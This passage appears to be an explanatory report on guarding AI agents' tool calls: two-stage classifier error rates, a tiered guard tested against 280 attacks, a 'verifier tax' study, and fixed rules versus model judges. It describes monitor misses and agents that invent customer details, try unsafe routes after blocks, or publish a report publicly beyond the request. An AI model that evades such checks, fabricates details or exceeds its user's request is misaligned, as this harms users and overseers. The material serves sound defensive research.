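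Anthropic reduces false alarms by using its judge in two stages. A fast first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage re-examines only the flagged actions, and the system blocks an action only if both stages flag it. Adding the second stage lowered false blocks to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, but raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than it should have.

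If one action in 10,000 were harmful, those rates would give about 48 false blocks for each correct one. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain, because a sample of 52 is consistent with a rate from about 9% to 30%.

These false blocks are tolerable because most don't need a person's attention. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to continue. The system involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

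### Parallax's order of checks

Parallax, from April 2026, starts with the most predictable checks. The agent can only propose actions, and a separate program passes each proposal through up to four tiers:

1. Fixed rules allow, block or escalate the action by its type and the files involved.
2. A list of 37 suspicious patterns and a small trained classifier examine what remains. Either can block.
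3. A separate language model judges unclear cases, up to 100 a day by default. It receives only the proposed action.
4. A person decides any case that is still open, and no answer within five minutes counts as a refusal.

An error in any tier also blocks the action. To test the system, Fokou bypassed the agent and sent harmful and harmless tool calls directly to the guard, as if an attacker fully controlled the agent.

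| Setting | Attacks blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The default setting skips the small classifier for seven kinds of action, such as writing files and sending email, where the classifier raised many false alarms. The language model judged the three missed attacks harmless, including an upload to a plausible address. Information about the task might have revealed the problem, but the model had none.

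These results probably overstate how well the system works. Early tests exposed gaps, and Fokou added rules and 17 patterns before reaching the reported scores, so the scores partly measure how well the rules fit these attacks. The system made no false blocks in 50 cases, but its true false-block rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, if one action in 10,000 were harmful, there would be nearly 600 false alarms for each true one.

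Of the 280 blocked attacks, the fixed rules stopped 43, the patterns and classifier stopped 163, the language model stopped 73, and a person stopped one. The fixed rules took less than a millisecond, while the two learned tiers typically took about two seconds each. There would have been no reason for any of these tiers to stop the payment to Harrow's false account, unless a fixed rule sent it to a person. Fokou recommends such a rule for irreversible outside actions, but the person would still have to call Harrow to check the account.

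### The verifier tax

Blocking a harmful step doesn't complete the task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, with and without a planning step and a language model that checked each action against the policy. For one model on retail tasks, the checker intercepted 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation.

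| Model and tasks | Completed, without → with checker | Completed without a violation, without → with checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

Dantas and colleagues use "verifier tax" for this gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely. The table shows little loss of success from adding the checker, although the term suggests one, because safe completion was already near zero without it. The clear drawback was extra computing, since the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

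Dantas and colleagues attribute the gap to agents trying other unsafe routes after a block, especially inventing customer details. But agents also invented details when there was no checker. In one such run, a customer declined to give identifying information, so the agent tried "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. A fixed rule could prevent this by accepting only identifiers that appeared earlier in the session. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low because nobody has replicated the figures.

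Some guards reduce task success, as FIDES did on AgentDojo, while the four airline gates raised it. The effect depends on how well the rules fit the work and whether the agent can recover from a block. Recovery is easier when the guard explains the rule, as ActPlane does.

### Simple guards alone, or with fallible layers

A company might reasonably stop at fixed rules. They are fast and inexpensive to run, and an auditor can rerun a disputed decision and find the rule responsible. Chen therefore requires that no decision depend on a model following its prompt. Learned checks are less consistent. When Yan had a model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs. A company that adds a model as a judge may also be tempted to give its agent broader permissions, which could reduce safety more than the judge improves it.

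But fixed rules do almost nothing to prevent some serious harms, including false statements and actions beyond the user's request. Anthropic reports that its classifier stopped an internal agent that had failed to upload a report and then tried to publish it on a public site. It also reports that, among real sessions flagged by its safety systems, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

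If the fixed rules always apply and the judge can only add blocks, the judge can't let through an action that the rules alone would have blocked. It can still cause false blocks and delays, and a blocked agent may try something worse, as happened in some of Ray's tests. The fixed rules also must not approve risky actions before the judge checks them. Many Claude Code users had set rules that allowed every Python command, and Python can do almost anything, so Anthropic suspends such rules while the classifier is on.

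A judge seems worth adding for emails, public posts and shell commands, because whether these are harmful often depends on their content or on what the user requested. For supplier payments, the company would probably gain more from confirming changed accounts by telephone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.
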